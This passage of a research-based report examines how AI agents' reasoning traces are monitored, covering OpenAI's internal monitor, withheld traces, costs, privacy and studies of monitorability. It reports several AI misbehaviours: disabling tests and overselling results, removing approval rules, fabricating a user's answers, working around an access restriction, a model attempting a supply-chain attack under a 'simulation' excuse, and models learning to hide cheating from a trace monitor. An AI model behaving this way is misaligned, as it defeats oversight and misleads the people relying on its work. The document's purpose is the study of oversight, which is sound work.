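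The monitor ran after a session ended, assigned each suspicious case a category and severity, and sent it to people for review. OpenAI counted its 30-minute target from the end of the session, so if an agent did something wrong in the first ten minutes of a three-hour session, the alert could arrive more than three hours later.

No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserved for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. Even if "tens of millions" meant only ten million sessions, that is about one moderate alert per 10,000. A monitor with the 5% false-alarm rate of the invoice example would have raised around 500,000 false alarms on the same traffic. OpenAI evidently set its threshold for moderate alerts much higher, which kept the number manageable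 for reviewers. However, a high threshold may cause the monitor to miss real misbehaviour.

OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure the rate of cases the monitor missed on open-ended traffic. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported through other channels and found others they hadn't reported, but employees can report only what they notice. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though Tarre reports that OpenAI considered this test easier than real use in several respects.

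One case it caught shows a practical reason companies might want this kind of monitoring. An agent that got an "Access is denied" error tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small pieces so that no single step looked wrong, then eventually found an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to the wording of its own instructions. Rewriting the instructions made similar incidents less frequent but did not stop them.

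The monitor did not reach the remaining traffic, less than 0.1%, which came mainly from bespoke or local setups. OpenAI said it was working to close the gap. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a later outside review, found gaps in the company's wider agent monitoring. By October, OpenAI's internal system had several layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally, a human response (OpenAI, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). OpenAI says the system is meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates.

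The 99.9% figure covers OpenAI employees using OpenAI's agents on the company's own systems. OpenAI could see the raw traces, decide what to store and change the agent's instructions when something went wrong. It also stood to lose if an agent damaged its code or leaked its secrets. When a customer runs an agent, the provider still holds the trace but may know little about the task. The provider also often has less reason to check the trace than the customer does, because much of the loss from a bad edit falls on the customer. The customer knows what it asked for but often can't see the trace.

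### Why many deployers have nothing to check

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw reasoning of their leading models from ordinary customers and offer summaries instead. OpenAI lets developers choose how detailed the summaries are. Anthropic also returns an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and Gemini can return an encrypted "thought signature". According to the API reseller APIYI, developers have to send this signature back for the model to keep its train of reasoning. None of these lets a deployer's monitor read the original text.

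Summaries can also fail. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, reports that one summary setting began returning nothing. Someone who replied reproduced the problem on three GPT-5 models and passed it on to OpenAI. The other two settings still worked, so this was a fault rather than a policy. A deployer that relied on concise summaries for monitoring would have had an empty record while its requests otherwise worked.

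When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it gave three reasons for hiding the raw chain of thought: user experience, competitive advantage and its own ability to monitor the reasoning. User experience explains why a chat product might show a summary, since most people don't want to scroll through thousands of words of false starts, but it doesn't explain why a business customer can't obtain the original for a machine to read.

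OpenAI's monitoring argument is better. The company wanted to let the model reason freely, without training the trace to follow its content policies, but it didn't want to show users the uncensored result. If customers could see the raw traces, OpenAI would face pressure to clean them up, which would make them less useful for monitoring. This is a good reason to hide raw traces from users, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a deployer's monitor that would keep them confidential. Some deployers would no doubt show them to users anyway.

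Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training their models on OpenAI's reasoning. That fear is well founded. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces taken from a Google Gemini model. The fine-tuned model outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The open model was already capable, so the traces don't fully explain the result, but the experiment showed how much a rival could gain from a small number of them. A few months later, in May 2025, Google replaced Gemini's visible thoughts with summaries in its AI Studio. The timing is consistent with a desire to prevent copying, but it doesn't prove that was the reason.

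Anthropic has been vaguer. In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, it said that summarised thinking prevents misuse, which could mean copying, attacks on the model's safeguards or both. Some reasoning on Bedrock reaches deployers only in encrypted form. AWS says in *ReasoningContentBlock* that the model provider encrypted it "for safety reasons" and that the encryption doesn't affect the quality of the responses. Deployers can't check that reasoning, even if they are willing to pay to do so.

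Providers share raw traces when they trust the reader. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a risk assessment by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. A few outside evaluators are much easier to supervise than thousands of paying customers, some of whom might be rivals. But the evaluators' access shows that providers choose who may read the traces and on what terms.

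Developers of closed models give deployers only a summary of the reasoning trace, so deployers cannot monitor the reasoning they pay for. This choice is commercial, but it has little to do with the price of monitoring. Even if checking were free and instantaneous, these deployers would still have only a summary to check. Deployers of open models such as DeepSeek-R1 do receive the full trace.

### Privacy and zero-retention contracts

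A trace may contain anything the user typed or the agent found, including medical details, passwords and unpublished business plans. It may also contain guesses about the user that appear nowhere else. Monitoring a trace therefore raises privacy questions even if no person reads it. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, Ansari (2026) notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring how a company trains a model. He considers the law on this kind of monitoring less developed than the technology.

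OpenAI had a monitor read all of its internal agents' interactions but showed people only the ones that looked problematic. Staff see fewer conversations this way, but the conversations must still be stored until the monitor has finished with them, and a false alarm still sends an innocent conversation to a reviewer.

Some business customers have zero-retention terms, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and outputs after returning the response. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide says that for these customers, the encrypted reasoning is passed back and forth with each request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it between requests. Under such terms, a monitor that runs 30 minutes after a session ends has nothing to read.

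A provider that deletes reasoning traces afterwards can still check them while producing the answer, if the contract allows it. But the customer would then have to wait for the check or accept that it might finish after the response is sent, and the provider would lose the discount for delayed processing. Alarms would also be difficult to investigate, because if the monitor keeps only a score and deletes the trace, nobody can later establish whether the score was right. Zero retention is a privacy exemption, but it leaves only the slowest and most expensive form of monitoring, so it can be hard to tell whether traces go unchecked because of privacy or cost.

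### The case that cost drives the gaps

Companies have little to gain from announcing that they skip a safety check to save money, so the absence of such announcements is only weak evidence that they don't. In at least some cases, monitoring is expensive enough to give them a motive. A frontier monitor that follows every step of a long agent session can cost more than half as much as the agent, even with caching, and a strong monitor can cost several times as much as a cheap agent.

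Some developers cite cost when explaining why they narrow similar checks. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, has an option that restricts a Bedrock guardrail to the user's latest message. The project says this "can improve performance and reduce costs in multi-turn conversations". The option concerns users' messages, not reasoning, but the logic applies at least as well to traces, which are often longer. OpenAI similarly describes using cheap classifiers to select which content its more expensive Safety Reasoner would check.

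Many of the other explanations are also about cost. False alarms, for example, take people time to review. In the invoice example, the monitor wrongly flagged 49 of 1,000 runs. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and needs five minutes for each, the reviews cost $245. Having GPT-6.2 Astra check 1,000 requests of the size priced earlier would cost $112. On these assumptions, reviewing the false alarms would cost more than twice as much as running the monitor, even before counting reviews of the 15 real cases. Blocking a safe answer can also lose a customer. NVIDIA's concern about false alarms may therefore be partly economic, though NVIDIA doesn't put it that way.

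Engineering work costs money as well. Someone has to extract the trace, write a policy, test it, store the results securely and decide who responds to alerts overnight. A company with a small product and no recent incident might reasonably put this off for a long time. *Beyond Training* surveyed 20 tools for overseeing models in use and found that 15 already had some commercial technology behind them, but Ansari cautions that this doesn't make them complete or hard to evade. Much of the expense comes from turning an available component into a working monitor.

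### The case that it doesn't

The cost of monitoring doesn't predict well which traces go unchecked. A small model can read a frontier model's trace for about 3% or less of what the agent costs, and a word search in NeMo is practically free. Yet NVIDIA left traces out by default in one version and left deployers to write their own rules in the next. OpenAI used a frontier model to monitor nearly all of its internal coding traffic, which is about as expensive as monitoring gets. The traffic it missed came mainly from unusual setups, which is an integration problem.

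Cost also doesn't easily explain why Amazon excludes reasoning traces. AWS charges for guardrails by the amount of text, and *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* adds that it charges for each policy the customer has configured. Checking a long trace along with the answer could multiply the customer's bill by 11, but AWS would receive that money. If price were the only problem, AWS could offer trace checking as an option. AWS hasn't said why it doesn't. It may have expected complaints about the bills, or its filters may produce too many false alarms on reasoning, as NVIDIA's did. AWS cut its prices steeply in December 2024 but still excludes traces.

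Delay is a reason to avoid only some checks. Microsoft estimates that each scan point adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds, depending on the length of the text and the number of controls. An extra scan at each of 50 steps would add 2.5 to 5 seconds to a session, if traces took no longer to scan than other text. A frontier monitor would be slower. Monitoring after the fact doesn't delay the agent, so delay can't explain why a company that stores its traces never reads them.

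Unchecked traces are hardest to attribute to cost when the provider withholds them. Deployers using closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can't pay to see the raw reasoning through the ordinary interface, and the providers' known motives for withholding it are competition, safety and presentation. Visible traces are easy to extract. In Microsoft's tutorial for R1, a single line of code separates the reasoning from the answer.

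| What goes unchecked | Reason given | Documented cost motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Traces in NeMo 0.16, by default | False alarms on safe responses | No |
| Reasoning in Bedrock's built-in guardrails | None | No |
| Gemini traffic while Model Armor is unreachable | Availability | No |
| Under 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic | Bespoke and local setups | No |
| Raw traces withheld from OpenAI's customers | User experience, competition, OpenAI's own monitoring | No |
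| Stored traces under zero-retention terms | Privacy | No |
| Earlier user messages, with an option in Strands Agents | Speed and cost | Yes, but not for traces |
| Content that OpenAI's smaller classifiers cleared | Time and computing power | Yes, but for harmful content |

On this evidence, cost is not the main reason for the documented exemptions. Secrecy is a better explanation for closed models, and the only reason a guardrail maker has given for excluding traces is false alarms. Cost is a more plausible explanation for how much customer traffic a provider monitors for cheating and deception, and for a deployer's decision not to build a monitor at all, but these are the decisions companies publish least about. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company calculated the cost and refused to pay it or never considered the question. It would help to know how many NeMo users turn on trace checks,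 and whether those with expensive agents do so more often, but NVIDIA's guides do not include these figures.

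## What do reasoning traces reveal, and how far can they be trusted?

Monitors that read reasoning traces can catch much more cheating than monitors that see only actions and answers. In one OpenAI study, access to the trace raised the share of cheating caught from 60% to 95%. But when the same researchers rewarded a model for keeping suspicious reasoning out of its trace, the model learned to do so and kept cheating. A clean trace is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than an incriminating trace is of bad behaviour, and how much weaker depends largely on how the developer trained the model.

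### Watching a model learn to cheat

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that they had used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger OpenAI reasoning model during its training. In each coding task, the stronger model had to add a feature to a program and make a set of automated tests pass. GPT-4o had simple instructions to look for signs that the stronger model had hacked or skipped the tests instead of writing code that worked.

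During training, the agent discovered two shortcuts that worked on nearly every task. One ended the run before all the tests could finish, and the other made the program skip tests. Both left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could find them afterwards with a simple search. They used the results to check the accuracy of two monitors, one that saw only the agent's tool calls and final outputs and one that also saw the trace.

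| | Actions and outputs only | With the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, ending the run early | 40% | 93% |
| Recall, skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Recall, both shortcuts | 60% | 95% |
| Precision, both shortcuts | 81% | 77% |

Precision is the share of flags that match the answer key. For every 100 uses of the shortcuts, the monitor would catch 60 and raise about 14 other flags without the trace, and would catch 95 and raise about 28 other flags with it. Some of those other flags were probably correct. The monitor checked for any kind of cheating, but the answer key covered only two shortcuts, so a correct flag for something else would count as a mistake.

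The trace helped much more with runs that ended early than with skipped tests, which the monitor could usually recognise from the code.

If these recall figures applied to the invoice agent, which faked its test in 20 of 1,000 runs, a monitor would catch 12 fakes without the trace and 19 with it. At the prices given earlier, having GPT-6.2 Astra read the trace as well would add 8 cents a run, or $80 in total. That is about $11 for each of the seven extra catches, not counting the cost of reviewing the additional false alarms. But the recall figures come from one kind of task and could be lower on others.

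The monitor didn't need to be as capable as the agent. Baker and colleagues found that GPT-4o caught cheating by a model that was better at programming. The still weaker GPT-4o-mini also caught an appreciable amount, which is encouraging for companies that want to use cheap monitors, although it did considerably worse than GPT-4o.

Monitoring also helped the developer find and fix problems. The monitor, GPT-4o, detected the test-skipping shortcut before the researchers did, and the other shortcut at about the same time as they did. The researchers then fixed the bugs that made both possible. The monitor also found rarer tricks that worked only on particular problems, such as writing placeholder code where the tests checked too little or recovering the answer from files that someone had forgotten to delete. In one trace, the agent noted that the tests checked only a certain function and that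 a proper solution would be hard, then considered how to "fudge" the result.

The comparison is strongest for crude, widespread cheating because that is what the answer key contains. The researchers hadn't come across many hacks that the monitor missed, but they acknowledged they hadn't searched systematically. Subtler cheating that the agent didn't mention in its trace could be absent from both the monitor's flags and the answer key.

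### A broader set of tests

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a wider suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Reading the trace also helped in almost every setting there, so the advantage that Baker and colleagues found extends beyond two coding shortcuts.

OpenAI has since released datasets and code from the suite so that other developers can report results on the same tests. It also added results to the system cards (technical reports) for o3 and three versions of GPT-5. Repeating the same tests on successive models makes a decline easier to notice. Some of the evaluations use private or restricted data, though, so outsiders can't reproduce the whole suite.

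Tests like these need cases in which the researchers already know whether the agent misbehaved. They don't have that information for customers' traffic, and recall on a test may be a poor guide to recall on someone's unfinished software project.

### Coding agents in ordinary use

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. More than half came from the public dataset SWE-chat, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

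The study looked for two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells its work when its messages would give a reasonable user a materially better impression than the evidence in the session supports. It can do this without lying deliberately, for example by writing "all tests pass" without having run them. Zhang uses "monitor evasion" to mean weakening any check on the agent's own work, such as a code review, an approval rule or an automated test, without the user's permission. The invoice agent did both when it disabled a test and then reported success.

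Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions against a long written rubric for each behaviour. It recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether that was a close call and whether the case was severe. Severe cases were either flagrant, as when an agent makes a claim that its reasoning identifies as false, or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. The Transluce team drafted the rubrics with another Claude model and edited them by hand. They tested the rubrics on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the severe cases and compared the results with human labels for a small set of sessions. For each case flagged as severe, GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote the best argument that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn the verdict.

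| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The study's headline figure of roughly 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the public sessions. Across both collections, the rate is about 1.1% for each. The study doesn't establish whether the large difference between the collections comes from the users, the tasks or the models.

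A single user also accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases. According to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, this may be because that user's sessions had explicit rules about code review, which gave the agents more rules to break. The remaining cases amount to about 1% of the public sessions. Many other sessions had no check for an agent to evade, so the rate among sessions that did have one must have been higher than 1.9%, but the study doesn't report it.

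These rates are far higher than OpenAI's roughly one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, but the two organisations used different definitions and thresholds. Zhang's judge also had to resolve doubts about severity in the agent's favour, so the study may have missed severe cases. The judge had particular trouble with lies of omission, because it had to check the entire session to establish, for example, that an agent never launched a required review.

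### What the reasoning added in real sessions

In many of Zhang's examples, the agent's actions already show what it did, and its reasoning shows what it knew. One agent, while updating a set of tests, deleted one it couldn't get to work. The agent noted the deletion in its reasoning just before it wrote a report to the user that marked the tests as converted. From the record of edits alone, a monitor could have found the deletion but might have concluded that the agent had lost track of one test among many. The reasoning makes that explanation much less likely.

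Another user had asked for a workflow with several mandatory steps. The agent reasoned that it should respect the request, wrote that it was "tempted to skip the full ceremony", and then decided to make the change directly because the fix was small. The trace shows that the agent understood the instructions and chose not to follow them, whereas its actions alone could look like a misunderstanding.

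This distinction affects what a company might do next. If the agent misunderstood, clearer instructions may solve the problem. If it understood and went ahead anyway, more instructions may not help, and the company might want a check that the agent can't switch off.

Other cases could be detected without reading the reasoning. In one, the record of actions showed an agent removing the approval requirements that prevented it from merging its code, merging the code and then restoring the requirements. Zhang doesn't count the cases that only the reasoning revealed, so a company can't use the study to estimate how much misbehaviour it would miss in real sessions by leaving the traces unread. Baker and colleagues measured that difference, the increase from 60% to 95%, but in training.

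### What a trace can leave out

The main objection to relying on traces is that a model may not write down what influenced it. Suppose an agent chooses a supplier because a document it read praised the company, but writes that it compared prices. The trace would look sensible, so a monitor that read all of it could still miss the document's influence.

Baker and colleagues accept that a trace probably can't represent a model's entire reasoning process, but they argue that it doesn't have to, because a monitor only needs to predict particular properties of what the agent does, such as whether it will cheat on a test. They call a trace faithful with respect to a property if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that property. The supplier agent's trace could be unfaithful about why the agent chose the supplier and still reveal that the agent intended to exceed its budget.

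Even a faithful trace is useful only if the monitor can read it. In one of Zhang's sessions, an agent considered in Russian whether to fix a set of errors or turn off the checks that reported them, and chose to turn off the checks because it was quicker. A monitor that read only English would have missed the plan.

These two requirements make a monitor's failures hard to interpret. If any monitor can predict cheating from a trace, the trace must contain the relevant information in a form that monitor can read, so a company that catches something has proved its traces useful. If every available monitor fails, the information may be missing, or a better monitor may find it. A company that catches nothing therefore can't conclude that its traces are useless or that they are complete.

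A trace can also contain false statements. One agent that Zhang studied was supposed to interview a user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned an empty reply 16 times. After each empty reply, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had selected a specific option. It then saved the invented decisions in a file for other agents to follow. Nothing in the reasoning revealed an intention to deceive. A monitor that read only the trace would have seen an orderly interview, but comparing the trace with the tool's replies could have exposed the problem immediately.

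Excuses in a reasoning trace are harder to deal with. During a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack against real people who had no part in the test. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

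It is unclear whether the model believed its excuse while it was attacking, but a monitor that accepted the excuse would let the attack through either way. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring more difficult, and advise evaluators to treat the bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. The same advice would suit a monitor, which can use the trace to find out what the agent plans to do without accepting the agent's justification for it.

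Omissions and excuses in a reasoning trace do the most damage when a monitor has little other evidence. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Reading the trace should also be most useful in those cases.

### Training a model to look innocent

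If a monitor can spot cheating in a trace, a developer might be tempted to penalize the model during training whenever the monitor flags it. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model. They gave it small programs with failing tests and told it not to edit the tests, but left it able to do so. They counted a run as cheating if the finished program passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes to the tests.

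Researchers first trained an agent that was rewarded only for passing the tests. It cheated more and more as training went on, and it wrote about its plans so openly that by the halfway point a GPT-4o monitor reading only the trace caught nearly every case. They then trained another agent that was rewarded only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor.

The second agent produced more honest solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell almost to zero. In a typical trace, the agent discussed a few reasonable ways to fix the program and which files to look at. It then changed a test so that it would always pass.

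A developer who saw only the monitor's results would think the problem had gone away. The researchers could tell that it hadn't because they could detect cheating independently by restoring the original tests. More complicated tasks may not allow an independent check.

This result has limits. The monitor saw only the trace, and one that also saw the edits might have caught cheating this simple. The researchers also suspect that more complex hacks would be harder to carry out without revealing them in the trace, because the agent may need to reason through them explicitly. However, they expect models to get better at keeping such hacks out of the trace as they become more capable.

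Early in training, the agent punished for suspicious traces solved more problems honestly than the unpunished agent and cheated no more often. With further training, it learned to hide its cheating. A developer could in theory stop before that happened, but wouldn't know when to stop without an independent measure of cheating. Baker and colleagues conclude that it may be safer not to train against the trace and to use it only for monitoring.

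The monitor can still block bad work without being used to train the model. The researchers simulated this by having each agent try again whenever the monitor rejected its work, up to 32 times. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating that the monitor accepted began to rise quickly for the agent that had learned to satisfy the monitor, but stayed low for the agent trained without that pressure. By midway through training, however, the second agent often failed to produce anything acceptable in 32 attempts. Blocking kept the trace informative, but the developer had to pay for many failed attempts.

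Pressure on traces can also be indirect. If a developer fixes only the training bugs its trace monitor finds, the remaining bugs will tend to be ones the model exploits without any mention in its trace. If users choose between answers partly based on a summary of the reasoning, training on their choices can influence the reasoning. Baker and colleagues found no evidence of harm from their own bug fixes, but considered these effects worth investigating. Their findings also support OpenAI's argument for hiding raw traces from users.

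A developer may even grade traces during training by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had done this with some models, and concluded that it was unlikely to have substantially affected their monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence mostly reassuring. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added.

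### Can models control what they write?

Training can make a trace misleading. A model could also detect that someone is monitoring it and deliberately change what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported an attempt to measure whether models could do this.

Creating a model that really wants to escape monitoring is difficult, so the researchers tested whether models could follow harmless instructions about their traces. They made more than 13,000 tasks by combining questions from existing benchmarks with instructions such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. A model's score was the share of traces in which it followed the instruction.

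The 13 reasoning models scored only 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. They were better at controlling their answers. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the accompanying paper, gives the example of solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like this in its reasoning only 5% of the time.

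Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined when models reasoned for longer. It also declined with more reinforcement learning, falling more than tenfold over the training of one small open model. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

Long reasoning could be hard to disguise. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of keeping each step free of incriminating text, and the steps are independent. It would get through two steps cleanly 81% of the time, but through 50 steps only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Real steps aren't independent, and a capable model might do much better than 90%. Still, a monitor has many more chances to catch a model that has to plan something complicated.

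The test measures how well models follow instructions, which is an imperfect proxy for concealing misbehaviour. A model that fails to avoid a common word might still leave out a single damaging sentence. Poor control also doesn't protect against the problem that Baker and colleagues found, because training changed how their agent reasoned and it didn't have to follow an instruction about its trace. OpenAI similarly cautions that direct training pressure on traces could make them harder to monitor, even if models remain bad at controlling them.

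### Signs that traces are becoming less useful

The reassuring results on control date from early 2026. Since then, OpenAI has warned of declining monitorability, and so have Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute had already said in May that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without intervention. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents declining monitorability as a problem for overseeing agents while they work and for investigating incidents afterwards.

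The institute found that recent models could solve considerably harder mathematics problems without writing out their working than earlier models could, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. They were also better at leaving specified material out of their reasoning on request, though they still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. These tests gave models explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

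The findings weaken the argument that a model has to write out its reasoning. That argument was never very strong for simple misconduct. The invoice agent, for example, could decide to fake a test in a single step, with hardly any written reasoning. But simple misconduct is often visible in a model's actions, so traces matter more for plans whose individual steps look harmless. If models become able to work out such plans without writing them down, a monitor may find nothing suspicious in either the traces or the actions.

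*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each changes. If an agent misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 runs and the monitor catches 95% of those cases, it misses one. If misbehaviour falls by half but the monitor catches only 60% of cases, it misses four. Correct alarms would fall from 19 to 6, so a company that judged safety by the number of alarms would overestimate the improvement.

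### What a flag or a clean trace justifies believing

How much to believe a monitor depends on three rates: the share of runs in which the agent misbehaves (*p*), the monitor's recall (*r*) and its false-alarm rate (*f*). The chance that a flagged run contains real misbehaviour is

*pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

and the chance that an unflagged run contains misbehaviour is

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

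The table below uses the invoice agent's 2% misbehaviour rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Two of the recall figures are those Baker and colleagues measured on the coding shortcuts. The third is zero, which is close to what they found after their agent had learned to satisfy the monitor.

| Recall | Chance that a flagged run is bad | Chance that an unflagged run is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28% | 0.1% |
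| 60% | 20% | 0.9% |
| 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Most flags are false alarms even at 95% recall, so a flag justifies holding an action or looking more closely, but not concluding that the agent cheated. A flagged trace does give the reviewer something specific to check. If the trace contains a plan to replace a test and the record shows the agent replacing it, the company has strong evidence of what the agent did and good evidence that it did so knowingly. If the agent considered cheating but then solved the problem properly, there may be nothing to correct. Baker and colleagues argue that a bad thought shouldn't matter unless it eventually affects what the agent does.

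How much a clean trace lowers the chance of misbehaviour depends on recall, the share of misbehaviour that monitoring flags. With 95% recall, the chance falls from 2% to about 0.1% when no flag is raised. With zero recall, the chance stays at about 2%. The trace may look much the same in both cases, so reading it more carefully won't necessarily show how high recall is.

A company has more reason to trust a clean result if the monitor sees the raw trace along with the actions, the task requires long reasoning, and the developer hasn't trained the model to produce acceptable-looking traces. Deployers of closed models receive only summaries of the traces and usually have to take the developer's word about how the model was trained. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that even for developers, many monitoring techniques are new and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. The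 most direct way to estimate a monitor's recall is to run it on cases where the agent is known to have misbehaved. Recall can change with the model, so a company would have to repeat that test each time it switched models.

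## Does pressure to save tokens leave less reasoning to read?

Pressure to save tokens can leave less reasoning to read, but how much harder this makes monitoring depends on how far the developer shortens the trace and what the monitor is looking for. In small open models, a monitor could still detect when a user's views had swayed an answer after training had shortened traces by up to 70%. However, the tightest length limits made it much harder to detect when a misleading hint had swayed a medical answer. OpenAI's Astra writes shorter traces than its predecessor and is harder to monitor, although OpenAI doesn't attribute this to saving money.

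The financial motive to shorten a trace is stronger than the motive to leave it unread. In the earlier example of a request with 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a company saves 11.2 cents by skipping the Astra check. Halving the trace saves 20 cents in output tokens, plus 4 cents if the company still runs the check. At 100 tokens a second, the user also gets the answer 50 seconds sooner. A developer can want the lower cost and faster answer without thinking about monitoring. It can also get some of the same savings by moving the reasoning into the model's internal states, which leaves a monitor no reasoning text to read.

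### How a length penalty works

With a length penalty, reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a problem on the number of tokens as well as the result. The shorter of two correct attempts scores higher, so over thousands of problems the model learns to write less.

In October 2026, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three ways of applying this pressure. ThinkPrune cuts every attempt off at a fixed number of tokens and marks what is there. An attempt that finishes within the limit faces no pressure to get shorter. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction:

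reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − α × |target length − actual length|

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The third method, a group length penalty, compares attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets a length score:

length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

A 2,000-token attempt would score 0.5, a 4,000-token attempt 0.25, a 6,000-token attempt 0 and a 10,000-token attempt −0.5. The developer multiplies this score by a chosen weight and adds it to the mark for correctness. A wrong answer can still lose points for length, but it gets no bonus for being short, so the model isn't rewarded for guessing quickly.

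All three formulas count tokens the same way, whether they repeat a calculation or admit to cheating. The invoice agent's remark that the user "will only look at the total" doesn't help the tests pass, so a length penalty would favour an otherwise identical attempt without it. The plan to rewrite the test might stay in the trace if the agent needs to write it down to carry it out. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length among the ways reinforcement learning could harm monitorability, though it saw no material decline over two of its own frontier training runs.

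### What a shorter trace loses

Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied the three methods to open models with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used three length targets for L1, which gave them 15 trained versions to compare with the originals. They trained the models only on competition mathematics and tested them on other subjects.

They measured faithfulness by asking whether a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, another model sees a description of a patient and the original model's diagnosis, then predicts the diagnosis for a slightly different patient. It does this with and without the trace:

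faithfulness = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without) / (100% − accuracy without)

For the original Olmo3-7B, the trace raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 38% of the possible improvement. After L1 training with the smallest target, it raised accuracy from 65.2% to 72.7%, or 22% of the possible improvement. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 versions.

Faithfulness fell mainly because the trained models had become less consistent, not because text was missing from their traces. No explanation can help an observer predict an answer that changes from one attempt to the next. The original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and almost nobody else. One trained version predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for those patients, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal levels, though its traces still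 described glucose as the main risk factor. Across all 15 versions, changes in faithfulness tracked changes in consistency much more closely than changes in length. The group penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and slightly improved their faithfulness.

Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured it by adding a cue to each question and asking a monitor that read only the trace whether the cue had influenced the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when the monitor detects real influence without raising false alarms, and it is 0 when the monitor flags everything or nothing.

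When cues revealed what the user wanted to hear, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with traces up to 70% shorter. Other cues were sentences added to a medical question, claiming that most colleagues or most doctors favoured a particular wrong answer. On these cues, most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three models trained with the smallest L1 target lost more than 0.2. One of them, Qwen3-4B, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

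The short traces hid the influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the colleagues' opinion but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on clinical grounds. A search for the word "colleagues" would have found those traces, but a monitor that accepted the explanation would have cleared them.

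The two measures are useful for different decisions. If the invoice agent writes down its plan to fake a test, its trace is monitorable on that run, but it may be a poor guide to whether the agent would cheat on next month's invoices. A company needs monitorable traces to stop a bad edit, and it also needs traces that predict later behavior if it is deciding how much similar work to give the agent.

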